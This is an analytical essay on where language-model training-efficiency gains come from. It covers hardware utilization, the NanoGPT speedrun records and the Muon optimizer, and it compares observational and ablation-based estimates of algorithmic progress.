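| DeepSeek-V3 (Nvidia's benchmark) | 2026 | 256 GB200 | 34% |
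| Beam | 2026 | 6,144 GB300 | 21% |

Utilization roughly doubled between GPT-3 and PaLM but has shown no upward trend since. Llama 3's training ran about 16 times as fast per chip as GPT-3's. The H100's higher peak speed accounts for a factor of about eight, and better utilization for a factor of only about two.

The lowest recent utilization figures are from mixture-of-experts models, which do less arithmetic per token and need more communication. These models can still save training time despite low utilization. A mixture-of-experts model that needs a third of the FLOPs but runs at half the MFU finishes in two-thirds of the time. But if it needs half the FLOPs, the lower MFU cancels the whole saving, and a compute-equivalent gain measured in FLOPs would not show this.

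Epoch AI found that utilization grew by 1.1× per year across 22 models, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.0× to 1.2×. At that rate, utilization would account for about 7% of the growth in training compute. Epoch separately multiplied chip speed, number of chips and training time, and found that the product grew by about 4.3× a year. Direct estimates of training compute grew by about 4.2× a year. Because the two rates are so close, a large rise in utilization is unlikely.

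### The ceiling and the risk of counting gains twice

Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that engineering gains on a given chip can't keep compounding, because utilization can't exceed 100% and numbers can't be shorter than one bit. Byrnes guesses that engineers could speed up a hasty first implementation by perhaps 20× on fixed hardware, and that many months later, once they have made the easy improvements, they could speed it up by perhaps another 3×. In an earlier version of the essay, Byrnes estimated gains of up to 20× for this kind of work in general. The commenter who gave the MFU figures objected that utilization in large runs had varied by less than 2× in six years, and Byrnes accepted the point.

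The published figures mostly support the idea of a ceiling, though some projects are much further from it than others. Llama 3 reached 41% utilization, so perfect utilization would get 2.4× as much training from the same chips, or about 2× at the practical limit for an H100. Beam's 14% leaves room for a theoretical 7× gain, but eliminating every interruption and slow restart would bring only about 1.5×, because utilization was just 21% even when training ran normally. FP4 raises the ceiling, so MFU measured against the BF16 peak can exceed 100%. Hu's fastest version reached 88% on that measure, twice the BF16 figure. But this gain requires chips that support FP4, and each time the number of bits is halved, fewer halvings remain possible.

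Growing clusters make the accounting harder. In Byrnes's example, a company runs its chips at 60% utilization, then buys more. The new connections slow everything down and utilization falls to 40%, until engineers bring it back to 60%. Someone inside the company could reasonably call this a 1.5× improvement in efficiency. Suppose the company had doubled its chips. The actual computing speed changes as follows:

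- Before the purchase: 1 × 60% = 0.6
- After the purchase: 2 × 40% = 0.8
- After the repair: 2 × 60% = 1.2

Suppose a company doubles its chips, utilization falls by a third, and engineers then restore it. Training is now twice as fast as before the expansion. An analyst who credits 2× to compute and 1.5× to algorithms would get 3×, which is too high because the engineers only restored what the expansion had lost. Counting compute as FLOPs actually performed avoids the error, since that number already reflects utilization. The analyst can then multiply it by gains that reduce the FLOPs needed. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's estimate of yearly progress at AI companies contains a good deal of this double-counting, but Amodei hasn't published a breakdown that would allow a check.

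### Work that makes larger runs possible

Utilization has stayed flat, but without this engineering it would have fallen as clusters grew, and some runs would have been impossible. According to Nvidia's engineers, the intermediate results that training has to keep for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 can exceed 130 gigabytes per chip in BF16, while an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory. To make such a run fit, engineers have to store the numbers in fewer bits, recompute some results when they need them, or move them elsewhere.

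Failures give a similar result. According to *TrainMover* (2024), Llama 3's 16,000-chip job failed every 2.7 hours on average. If recovery and repeated work take 15 minutes per failure, 91% of the time is left for training, but if they take two hours, only 26% is left. With ten times as many equally reliable chips, a failure would come about every 16 minutes, and losing even 15 minutes to each would leave almost no time for training. Engineers would need much faster recovery or more reliable hardware just to keep the same goodput.

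Byrnes accepts that this work is necessary, and compares it to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which Alice has to run to stay in place. The disagreement is mainly about where to count it. The engineering is worth a great deal compared with what would have happened without it. Its compute-equivalent gain is undefined for a run that would not otherwise have fitted in memory. But in a historical record of compute and algorithms, most of its value already appears as growth in compute.

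Forecasters who extend the past growth of training compute already assume that engineers will keep larger clusters running efficiently, so they shouldn't add a separate multiplier for it. If the stock of chips stopped growing, people or AI systems could still write faster kernels, and throughput could rise as it has in GPT-2 reproductions. But a developer already at 40% utilization could gain only about another 2× that way, plus any gain from shorter number formats that its chips support.

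## The GPT-2 speed records: a documented series of small gains

The most detailed public account of small efficiency gains comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors post improved versions of one training program, and each version that beats the best time becomes a record. The code and training logs are public, often with a note on where the idea came from. METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes the latest record, an October 2026 run that took 6.7 seconds.

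### The rules and the starting point

The model has to reach a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using eight H100 chips. Under the late-2024 rules, as copied in BlinkDL's *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*, a variant of the contest's code, contestants may change the batch size but nothing else about how the program feeds in the data, and the model may use at most 124 million parameters for any one token. Contestants may change everything else, including the architecture. Because the dataset and chips stay the same, the gains can't come from a better dataset or better hardware.

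The speed records started from Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest version of GPT-2. It trained on 10 billion tokens, which takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, roughly 1,750 times less than a typical notable model of 2023. Its code already used the chips well, but its training recipe was close to the one from 2019, so contributors could make fast progress at first by adding what researchers had learned since.

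### How particular records worked

The table lists seven of the records, with METR's numbering.

| Record | Change | Time | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Newer components and a retuned learning rate | 45 → 31.4 minutes | 1.43× |
| 3 | Muon optimizer | 31.4 → 24.9 minutes | 1.26× |
| 7 | Upgrade from PyTorch 2.4.1 to 2.5.0 | 13.1 → 12.0 minutes | 1.09× |
| 12 | FlexAttention | 7.2 → about 5 minutes | about 1.4× |
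| 18 | Cap on output scores lowered from 30 to 15 | 214 → 204 seconds | 1.05× |
| 46 | Batch size that grows during training | 134.9 → 132.2 seconds | 1.02× |
| 62 | Extra embeddings for pairs of tokens | 104.9 → 99.3 seconds | 1.06× |

Muon changes how the optimizer updates the weight matrices. An ordinary update is much larger in some directions than in others, because a few patterns dominate the gradients. Muon makes it about equally large in all of them. Any matrix can be broken down into a set of directions with a size for each (its singular values), and Muon pushes every size towards 1. An exact calculation would be too slow, so Muon first shrinks the matrix until no size is above 1. It then applies this formula five times, where s is the size:

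s → 3.4445 s − 4.7750 s³ + 2.0315 s⁵

A size of 0.01 becomes 0.034, then 0.12, 0.40, 1.09 and finally 0.70. A size of 0.5, fifty times larger at the start, ends at 0.77. Muon does this with only matrix multiplications and additions, which GPUs do quickly. The sizes don't settle exactly at 1, but the contest's documentation reports that this hardly matters. It also reports that Adam needs about 1.5 times as many tokens as Muon, and that Muon adds less than 2% to the running time. Researchers who later tuned both optimizers carefully found a slightly smaller advantage of 1.3× to 1.4×.

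With the PyTorch upgrade, the same training method ran on newer software. FlexAttention, also part of PyTorch, makes it efficient to restrict which earlier tokens each token can draw on, by letting the chip skip much of the work for the excluded pairs.

Record 18 saved ten seconds by changing one number, the cap on the model's output scores, from 30 to 15. Before the model converts its raw scores into probabilities, the program limits them with the formula cap × tanh(score / cap), an idea from Google's Gemma 2 model. A raw score of 20 becomes 17.5 with a cap of 30 and 13.1 with a cap of 15, so the lower cap makes it harder for the model to become extremely confident about one token.

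Record 46 replaced the fixed batch size with one that rises in three stages. The final patch was fairly small, but its contributor told METR (2026) that it had taken about 40 hours of reading and experiments. Record 62 was more original. A language model normally looks up a list of numbers for each token, and this record added another list for each pair of neighbouring tokens. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens has about 2.5 billion possible pairs, far too many to store separately, so the program assigns them to a smaller table in which some pairs share an entry.

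### Where the 31× came from

METR used the AI coding tool Claude Code to grade every record by how hard the idea was to find and by where it came from. A "shallow" idea is a change such as a software upgrade or a retuned constant, and a "moderate" one is an adaptation that takes some expertise. A "deep" idea is novel or not obvious, and a "breakthrough" is new research that others adopt widely.

Shallow and moderate changes together account for about 21× of the 31× speedup. Deep ideas and breakthroughs account for the remaining factor of about 1.5, including 1.26× from Muon's first record. By origin, imported ideas account for 6.7×, adapted ideas for 3.0× and invented ideas for 1.6×, so on a logarithmic scale imported ideas contributed a little over half the gain and invented ideas about an eighth. These grades are subjective, and an idea can look shallower in hindsight than it did to the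 person searching for it.

Gains averaged about 4.6% per record, but few were close to that average. Contributors made most of the progress in the first eight months.

| Period | Improvements | Total gain | Average gain per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 19 | 15× | 15% |
| January 2025 to March 2026 | 57 | 2.1× | 1.3% |

Most of the early records came from importing or adapting existing techniques, and Muon was the only invention among the first 20. A company that already used a modern Transformer in 2024 could not have repeated that 15× gain. The 2.1× gain in the second period, or about 1.9× a year in training time, better indicates how much small changes can add to a good training recipe. About a third of the records from that period came from inventions.

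Small gains also accumulated steadily over a long period. METR's later study, which covers 82 records up to April 2026, found that training time had fallen by 57% since record 19 and that no single contribution had supplied more than 8%. METR estimated that changes contributors invented took about eight times as much effort per 1% gain as changes they imported.

### Fewer operations or faster ones

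A shorter run can come from doing fewer FLOPs or from doing them faster. Hans Gundlach used AI tools to estimate the tokens and FLOPs behind each record and found that FLOPs had fallen almost as much as time. Other changes, such as faster kernels and shorter number formats, contributed a net factor of only about 1.1× from 2024 to 2026. By that estimate, fewer FLOPs would account for about 28× of the 31× speedup.

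By November 2024, the program reached the target with 1.7 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, a 5.9× reduction, and the time had fallen by 5.8×. Jordan's *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's documentation, reports that by early 2025 the program needed 0.73 billion tokens and 3 minutes. By then, tokens had fallen by about 14× and time by 15×, so most of the speedup had come from learning more per token.

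Yet individual records suggest that engineering sped up training by much more than 1.1×. In autumn 2024, contributors upgraded PyTorch, spread Muon's calculations across the chips and switched the values passed between layers to 16 bits. Those three records gave a combined speedup of about 1.3×. In Brunborg's list of later records, the ones whose titles describe only faster code gave a further combined speedup of roughly 1.25× by March 2026. That is about a third of the gain in that period on a logarithmic scale.

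*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a contributor's account of part of 2025, gives a similar proportion. It attributes about 19 seconds of savings to changes in the learning method and 9 to engineering. One engineering change involved a set of fewer than 100 adjustable numbers that weight connections in the model. The program ran noticeably slower with 56 or 72 of them than with 64, so padding the set to the right length saved about 1.5 seconds. The contributor suspected that the chips read memory more efficiently with 64.

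Both findings can be right if the changes that saved FLOPs also made the remaining FLOPs slower to run. If so, much of the engineering went into keeping new components from slowing the program down. Muon reduced the number of tokens needed but added calculations to each step, which is why spreading those calculations across the chips brought such a large gain. Many later records added small gates and extra connections, which use few FLOPs but still take time. Gundlach's FLOP estimates are also rough, so the true net factor could be somewhat higher than 1.1×.

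The categories sometimes overlap. Muon multiplies a matrix by its own transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped). The result is symmetric, so a contributor wrote a kernel that calculates only half of it and copies the rest. The account lists this as engineering, but it also halves the arithmetic in that operation.

### Measuring progress since 2019

The contest started in 2024, so estimating progress since the original GPT-2 requires further assumptions. The totals that METR cites, 707× from Parker Whitfill and about 75× from Gundlach, differ mainly in what they include. Whitfill's includes software gains such as 16-bit arithmetic and FlashAttention. Gundlach's matches the fall in cost from the original GPT-2 to Karpathy's $672 replication in 2024, so it includes cheaper chips but leaves out all of the speedrun's gains.

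In FLOPs, however, both find that efficiency improved by about 1.6× to 1.7× a year. Gundlach gets his rate of 1.61× by spreading the speedrun's 28× reduction in FLOPs over the seven years from 2019 to 2026. He in effect treats the 2024 baseline as a 2019 recipe and assumes that the contest quickly applied what the field had learned since, plus some new ideas. Over only the 22 months of the contest, the same reduction would be about 6× a year. The longer period is more sensible because so many of the early ideas came from existing research.

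FLOP savings of 1.6× to 1.7× a year compound to between 27× and 41× over seven years. The rest of Whitfill's 707×, a factor of roughly 17 to 26, must come from running operations faster on the same chip. In a later study, METR describes a figure of around 700× as a reduction in the compute needed to train a model at GPT-2's level, which is misleading if compute means FLOPs. Whitfill also used NanoGPT data, so his agreement with Gundlach on the yearly rate isn't independent confirmation.

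Gundlach's estimate for the years before the contest probably understates the contribution of engineering. He attributed about 10× of the 2019–2024 fall in cost to cheaper hardware and the remaining 2.25× to better use of the chips. The hardware factor is based on an H100 performing 1,979 teraFLOP/s, which is twice its ordinary 16-bit peak. With the 16-bit figure of 989, hardware contributes only about 5.5×, and the remainder rises to about 4.5×. Either figure could still change considerably, because the 2019 cost and the number of times GPT-2 was trained on its text are uncertain.

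### The 600× fall in the cost of GPT-2

The $73 run that beat the full-size GPT-2's test score, at roughly a 600th of the original cost, used Karpathy's later program, nanochat. Karpathy, as quoted by Willison, says that many of the latest improvements to nanochat originated in the speedrun. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a rough guess at how the 600× reduction might break down:

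| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Engineering | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |

Byrnes put these numbers together as a plausibility check and didn't examine the code or run any experiments. The hardware factor comes from Epoch AI's estimate that FLOPs per dollar grow by 30% a year. The data factor reflects the change from WebText, which OpenAI built from pages linked on Reddit, to FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages. The tests measure knowledge and reasoning, so Byrnes expects data to matter more here than for validation loss.

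The published prices and chip speeds support the hardware factor. At 420 teraFLOP/s each, OpenAI's 32 TPU devices could have performed up to 8.1 × 10²¹ operations in 168 hours. Karpathy's eight H100s could have performed up to 8.7 × 10¹⁹ in 3.04 hours, about 94 times fewer. Each operation also cost about 6.3 times less in the newer run. Multiplying the two factors gives the 600× reduction in cost.

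The other three factors in the table multiply to 100×, close to the required 94×, but the cost comparison doesn't show how to divide the gain among them. If better data contributed only 2× to 4×, Gundlach's guess for data quality alone, the other changes would have to contribute 24× to 47×. Byrnes's figures for learning algorithms and engineering give only 12.5×. Some of the difference could come from repeating the training text less often, which Gundlach counts separately from data quality. The tweaks' share is therefore uncertain by a factor of at least two.

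### Whether the gains carry over to larger models

A method that works on a model with 124 million parameters may not work on one a thousand times larger. Jordan, who founded the contest, agreed in its documentation that some of the methods were unlikely to scale. But he also reported that the October 2024 program, when used to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, matched GPT-2's score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, at 2.5 times lower cost than Karpathy's program. On the small model, the same program was between 3.4 and 3.8 times as fast as the baseline. About 70% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, remained after a twelvefold increase in size, though the 1.5-billion-parameter comparison used a test score and the smaller one used loss.

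Gundlach found much the same pattern. On the contest's second track, for a model with 350 million parameters, the gains look similar to those on the small model but slightly smaller. Muon has also been used to train commercial models, as METR notes, so at least one idea from the contest has proved useful far beyond its original scale.

The total gain is less well supported. Gundlach compared the speedrun with controlled experiments that he and his colleagues had run on individual components. For 2019 to 2023, those experiments imply an efficiency gain of 2.85× at about this scale, while the speedrun's yearly rate implies 6.77×. He suggests that the difference comes partly from tricks that work only on the contest's model, partly from overfitting to the contest's target, and partly from useful changes that the experiments left out. If the first two explain the whole difference, only about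 55% of the speedrun's gain for those years, on a logarithmic scale, would be useful elsewhere.

Short runs may also favour different methods from long ones. The baseline trained on about 80 tokens per parameter, but the early-2025 version trained on only about 6. By then, contributors were selecting changes that helped a model learn quickly from very little text. Commercial developers usually train on far more text per parameter, and some changes that speed up the beginning of a run make little difference by the end.

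### Timing noise, failed ideas and overfitting

The later records are so close together that differences between machines can be larger than the gains. In an example from METR's later study, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but a contributor who ran the same code measured 86.74. The contributor's improved version took 86.22 seconds, still slower than the official record. The organiser subtracted the measured improvement of 0.52 seconds from the official time, giving a new record of 85.58. The comparison is fair because both versions ran on the same machine, but confirming a 0.6% gain still takes many repeated runs.

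Changes in measurement also affect the recorded times. When the organisers retimed record 21 in 2025, its time rose from 176 to 179.8 seconds, and the newest version of PyTorch added another second. The 3.8-second increase from retiming was larger than the improvement from a typical record that year.

The published list leaves out failed attempts. The two contributors METR interviewed spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. One record, a gain of 0.7%, took about 25 hours, roughly 20 of them spent on ideas that mostly failed. Another came from a list of about 30 ideas that a contributor tested over three days. For a third, a gain of 0.3%, the contributor spent most of a couple of days on tuning that didn't help, then stumbled on a small change to the learning rate that did. So the list shows how much the successful changes added, but not how often a new idea succeeds or how many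 good ones remain. Testing many ideas also makes it more likely that a lucky result looks like a gain.

Some changes improve the contest result without improving the training method much. Contributors let the model use more distant tokens during validation than during most of training, which lowers the measured loss. Another record came from tightening a limit on the number of documents in a batch to suit the document lengths in FineWeb, and that limit would have to be set again for different text. Because the contest has a single target on a single dataset, it rewards such adjustments as much as improvements that help elsewhere.

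### From 86 seconds to 6.7

After March 2026, contributors kept making small improvements and cut the time from 86 to 67.6 seconds. The next record combined several larger changes, including more 8-bit arithmetic, a new set of optimizers, fewer layers and a lookup table with 84.6 million rows for short sequences of tokens. It took 39.9 seconds, a 1.7× speedup.

Brunborg then cut the time to 6.7 seconds, a speedup of almost 6×. This one change gave a larger speedup than the dozens of records set from January 2025 until then, which together gave 5.4×. The new time was about 1/400 of the 45-minute baseline.

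The method uses the computer's ordinary processors (CPUs), which had been mostly idle while the GPUs trained the model. The CPUs search the training data for repeated sequences of tokens and build a table of what usually comes next. When a sequence from the table appears, the program gives the model the most common continuations as extra input, and the model learns how much weight to give them. A lookup table can store a phrase after one appearance, whereas language models are poor at memorizing phrases that appear only a few times.

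The hints come from 37 billion tokens of text, about 50 times as much as the early-2025 version used for training. This goes well beyond a tweak, because it gives the model a new source of information while it makes predictions. It also changes what the target loss of 3.28 means. The target is an average over all the validation text, so a model that predicts repeated phrases almost perfectly can reach it while doing worse on everything else. In some passages from *Moby-Dick* and other texts that appear only a few times in the 37 billion tokens, a model without hints had a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while Brunborg's had a loss of 0.03 to 0.19. Most of the gain, however, came from more ordinary repeated phrases.

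Brunborg's model therefore reached the same average loss as the earlier record-holders but is probably weaker on text with no close match in the table. A larger model trained on far more text might also gain less from the hints, since it would memorize more of the repeated phrases without them.

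## How much of a decade of efficiency gains came from small changes

The speed contest documents how small changes added up on one small model over two years, but nobody kept a comparable log for the longer period in which language models became commercial products. Researchers have to reconstruct that history from the published results of many models or from experiments that put old components back into a modern one. The first method seems to leave a gain of about 1,000× unexplained by the best-known breakthroughs, while the second finds less than 3×.

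### The estimate from published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, of which 231 came with enough information to use. Each had a score on one of three standard text collections. The group took the Chinchilla loss formula, dropped the irreducible loss, and assumed that a model's effective size and effective data grow with the calendar:

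loss = A / (N × e^(aY))^α + B / (D × e^(bY))^β

N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and Y is the number of years since a reference date. If a is 0.5, a model performs as well as one 1.65 times as large (e^0.5) built with the previous year's methods. Compute is proportional to N × D, so efficiency grows at a rate of a + b.

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of this formula by how well they predicted models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gave a total gain of about 22,000×. (Gundlach and colleagues date the same total from 2012.)

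Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive, and their data don't directly show a gain of even 10,000×. The total also depends heavily on the halving time. Over nine years, a halving time of 14.3 months gives a gain of about 190×, while one of 4.5 months gives about 17 million×.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" puts the Transformer's contribution at 7.2×, or about a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and the Chinchilla correction at 2× to 4×. Dividing the total gain of 22,000× by both leaves roughly 1,000× for everything else, including better data, which the method can't separate from better algorithms.

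That 1,000× may not have come from a long series of small improvements. The formula ties progress to the date, and training compute grew steadily over the same years. If one innovation helps more as runs get larger, its growing benefit shows up in the formula as new progress every year. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents could change, which would capture such an effect. These predicted the held-out models almost as well, so the data aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

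### Differences between developers

The formula also treats all developers in a given year as having equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work, which biases the estimate. If the developers with the most data also have the best methods, the formula attributes some of the improvement to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. It overestimates progress if a developer with much better methods can lead the field without an enormous training run. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when the correlation between data and methods was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5.

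One comparison suggests that the estimated rate of progress is too high. Controlled experiments put β, the exponent for data, at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. The estimated rate has β in its denominator, so as a first pass Whitfill suggests that it could be nine times too high. A full ninefold correction would reduce 22,000× to about 3×, because the total depends exponentially on the rate. That is implausibly low, since Transformers beat LSTMs by more than that even in tiny controlled experiments. Whitfill also warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Still, a co-author of the original study called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in an Epoch AI newsletter.

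The assumption of equal methods is wrong for recent models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models and found that some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Those differences partly reflect better data and learning from larger models, not training recipes alone. Developers of larger models seemed somewhat less efficient, which would make Ho and colleagues' estimate too high, but the relationship wasn't statistically significant.

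### Putting old components back

Controlled experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides how much compute each method gets. Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and retuned the learning rate. They then measured how much extra compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Older version | Newer version | Gain |
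|---|---|---|
| Normalization after each main operation | Normalization before it | 1.87× |
| SGD | AdamW | 1.67× |
| Sinusoidal position encoding | Rotary position encoding | 1.44× |
| GeLU activation | SwiGLU activation | 1.17× |
| Layer normalization | RMSNorm, a simpler form | 1.09× |
| Other learning-rate schedules | Cosine decay | under 1.05× |
| Adam | AdamW | negligible |

No single change gives a 2× gain, although changing both the position and the type of normalization gives about that much. The SGD figure is for a small batch of 64 sequences. At batch sizes above 128, the group found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer with SGD.

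Measuring only the compute a tweak saves can also understate its value. Gundlach and colleagues note that RMSNorm and better schedules saved little compute but made training much more stable, which matters more when a failed run costs millions of dollars.

The group then reverted four components together: the activation function, the normalization, the position encoding and the schedule. Multiplying their separate gains predicts a combined gain of 3.55×, but the modern version was only 1.33× as efficient as the reverted one. For the step from an LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplying the gains predicts 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×.

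### Why the gains don't multiply

Gundlach and colleagues offer an analogy with cars. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. Someone who swapped the parts one at a time would overestimate how much each had improved.

The same thing can happen in a training recipe. Suppose two new components each improve an old recipe by 1.1× alone but by 1.5× together, because they work better in combination. Removing either one from the new recipe reduces the gain from 1.5× to 1.1×, a loss of 1.36×. Multiplying the two losses gives 1.86×, which is more than the 1.5× the components contributed together.

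When components fix the same weakness, removing them one at a time underestimates their combined gain. If each of two components gives 1.4× alone and the pair gives 1.5×, removing either one reduces the gain by a factor of only 1.07. Multiplying those two losses gives 1.15×, which is too low. Adding each component separately to the old recipe and multiplying the gains would give 1.96×, which is too high. The reinforcement-learning recipe that Khatri and colleagues studied showed this pattern, since removing any one component made little difference to the performance ceiling.

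Part of the shortfall in Gundlach and colleagues' experiment may come from how they measured it. Curves fitted across many model sizes gave the 1.33× gain, which is 22% of the predicted gain on a logarithmic scale. Individual training runs gave 2.7× for the same four changes, or 78%. The changes clearly gave less than predicted, but how much less is uncertain.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found that the gains from individual components multiplied almost fully when the components were combined. They added components to a simplified GPT-2, trained each version for 50,000 steps, and counted how many steps each needed to match the baseline's final loss.

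| Change | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Product of the three | 3.65× | 1.92× |
| All three together, as measured | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Sanderson and colleagues added components while Gundlach and colleagues removed them. Their starting models also differed, since the 3.5× figure includes the benefit of having layer normalization at all, and Gundlach and colleagues' old-style Transformer already had it.

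Sanderson and colleagues classify these three changes as independent of compute, yet the combined gain roughly halved when the model doubled in size. Noise may explain some of that drop. FlashAttention performs the same calculation as ordinary attention, so its 6% gain in steps on the smaller model is probably random variation. Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. On the larger model, sparse attention, another change, reached a lower final loss than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542), so its gain should be above 1 by the study's definition, but it is reported as 0.96×. The 3.5× is therefore best treated as a result for one very small model.

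### Rebuilding the total for 2023

In Gundlach and colleagues' scaling runs, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, while the gains from the four reverted tweaks, and from switching from SGD to AdamW, stayed nearly constant. If all changes behaved like these tweaks, experiments on small models could not come close to 22,000×.

The group extended its fitted curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, its figure for a notable model in 2023, and combined three sources of progress for a total of 3,360×. Because the gains multiply, their shares have to be calculated from logarithms:

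| Source | Gain | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 5.86 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7× | 1.31 | 16% |
| Scale-invariant changes | 2.6× | 0.96 | 12% |

The last row appears to combine about 1.3× from the tweaks in the ablations with 2× from mixture-of-experts models. Gundlach and colleagues took the 2× from other research and did not test it themselves.

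An earlier version of the paper gave a total efficiency gain of 6,930× for 2023 and 21,400× for the larger training runs of 2025. The abstract on the ICML conference site still gives the 2023 figure. The total for 2023 has since halved, but the share from scale-dependent changes fell only from 89% to 88%.

### How much of it was tuning

The answer depends mostly on whether the Chinchilla correction counts as a hyperparameter change. The possible totals are:

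| What counts as a small change | Gain | Share of the 3,360× |
|---|---|---|
| Tweaks in the ablations | 1.3× | 3% |
| Those tweaks and mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Those tweaks and the Chinchilla correction | 4.8× | 19% |
| Everything except the switch from LSTMs | 9.6× | 28% |

Tweaks, as defined so far to exclude mixture-of-experts, account for either 3% or 19% of the efficiency gains. Both figures depend on uncertain measurements. Replacing 1.3× with the 2.7× from individual training runs, while keeping the total the same, raises them to 12% and 28%. Using Epoch AI's constants in the Chinchilla formula reduces the correction to 2.4× and lowers the 19% to 15%.

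These shares also use the LSTM as the starting point. A developer who already had a Transformer in 2018 could get only the remaining 9.6×, and half of that, on a logarithmic scale, came from the Chinchilla correction to the ratio of training data to parameters. If that correction counts as tuning, tuning supplied about 70% of this smaller gain.

### How the reference method changes the rate

The choice of starting point affects the measured speed of progress as well as its sources. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in how much compute they use. Compared with an LSTM, their efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year without any new invention, because the LSTM benefits less from extra compute. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the gain stays at 2×, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

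For this reason, much of the progress that Ho and colleagues measured may have come from the growth in compute. Forethought illustrates this with figures from the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the efficiency gain up to 2025 would have been 155× instead of 21,400×, and most of the 155× would still have come from replacing LSTMs.

The estimated gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers depends on which model's compute is held fixed. According to the fitted curves, a Transformer can match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs using about 1/360 of the compute, but an LSTM would need about 3,600 times more compute to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. The reported 352× is close to the first figure. Using the second would make the total gain several times larger, enough to reach Ho and colleagues' 22,000×, and would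 make the tweaks' share even smaller.

### Whether the LSTM gap is really that large

The 352× estimate is a long extrapolation from small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues ran all their final experiments in three days on eight V100 chips. As Epoch AI points out, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so the estimate extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond them.

When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, keeping the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed, the total efficiency gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. On a logarithmic scale, the 2.6× gain from scale-invariant changes is 15% of the lower total and 9% of the higher one, so the share from these changes is much more certain than the total.

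Translation results from 2017 provide a rough check at higher compute. Using figures from the original Transformer paper, Sanderson and colleagues compare a Transformer that used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs with an older system that needed 7.7 × 10¹⁹ for similar quality, a gain of 23×. At a larger scale, the figures were 2.3 × 10¹⁹ and 1.2 × 10²¹, a gain of 52×. Gundlach and colleagues' curves predict gains of roughly 90× and 190× at those levels. The gain did increase with compute, but it was only about a quarter as large as predicted. The comparison is loose because the second older system combined several convolutional networks and wasn't an LSTM. If the 352× figure were also four times too high, the tweaks' share would rise only from 3% to 4%.

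Better hyperparameters might also narrow the gap between the LSTM and the modern Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues took most of their LSTM settings from Melis and colleagues, but those settings suited small datasets. Turning off dropout lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, that improvement is equivalent to about 8× the compute, which is as large as the gap measured at a loss of 5.3. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that undiscovered settings could shrink the gap or even change how it grows, as happened when researchers tuned SGD properly.

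They did tune the learning rate separately for each architecture at 11 sizes, and confirmed that a two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version. Using sequences of only 128 tokens may also have favoured the LSTM, because transformers probably have a larger advantage on long texts.

A modernised LSTM called xLSTM has since caught up with the Transformer. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, trained 672 models with between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOPs, and xLSTM reached a lower loss than a standard Transformer for the same compute throughout that range. xLSTM is more than a tuned LSTM, since it uses a different memory cell that can process a sequence in parallel. But it also alternates those cells with the same kind of feed-forward layers that Transformers have, so some of the 352× may come from parts that both modern designs share. An experiment that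 swaps whole architectures can't measure how much.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Ho and colleagues' estimate is 6.5 times as large as the 3,360×. Better data probably explains some of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues also left out improvements in tokenizers, which divide text into tokens, and any tweaks they didn't test. The speedrun's faster progress suggests the untested tweaks matter.

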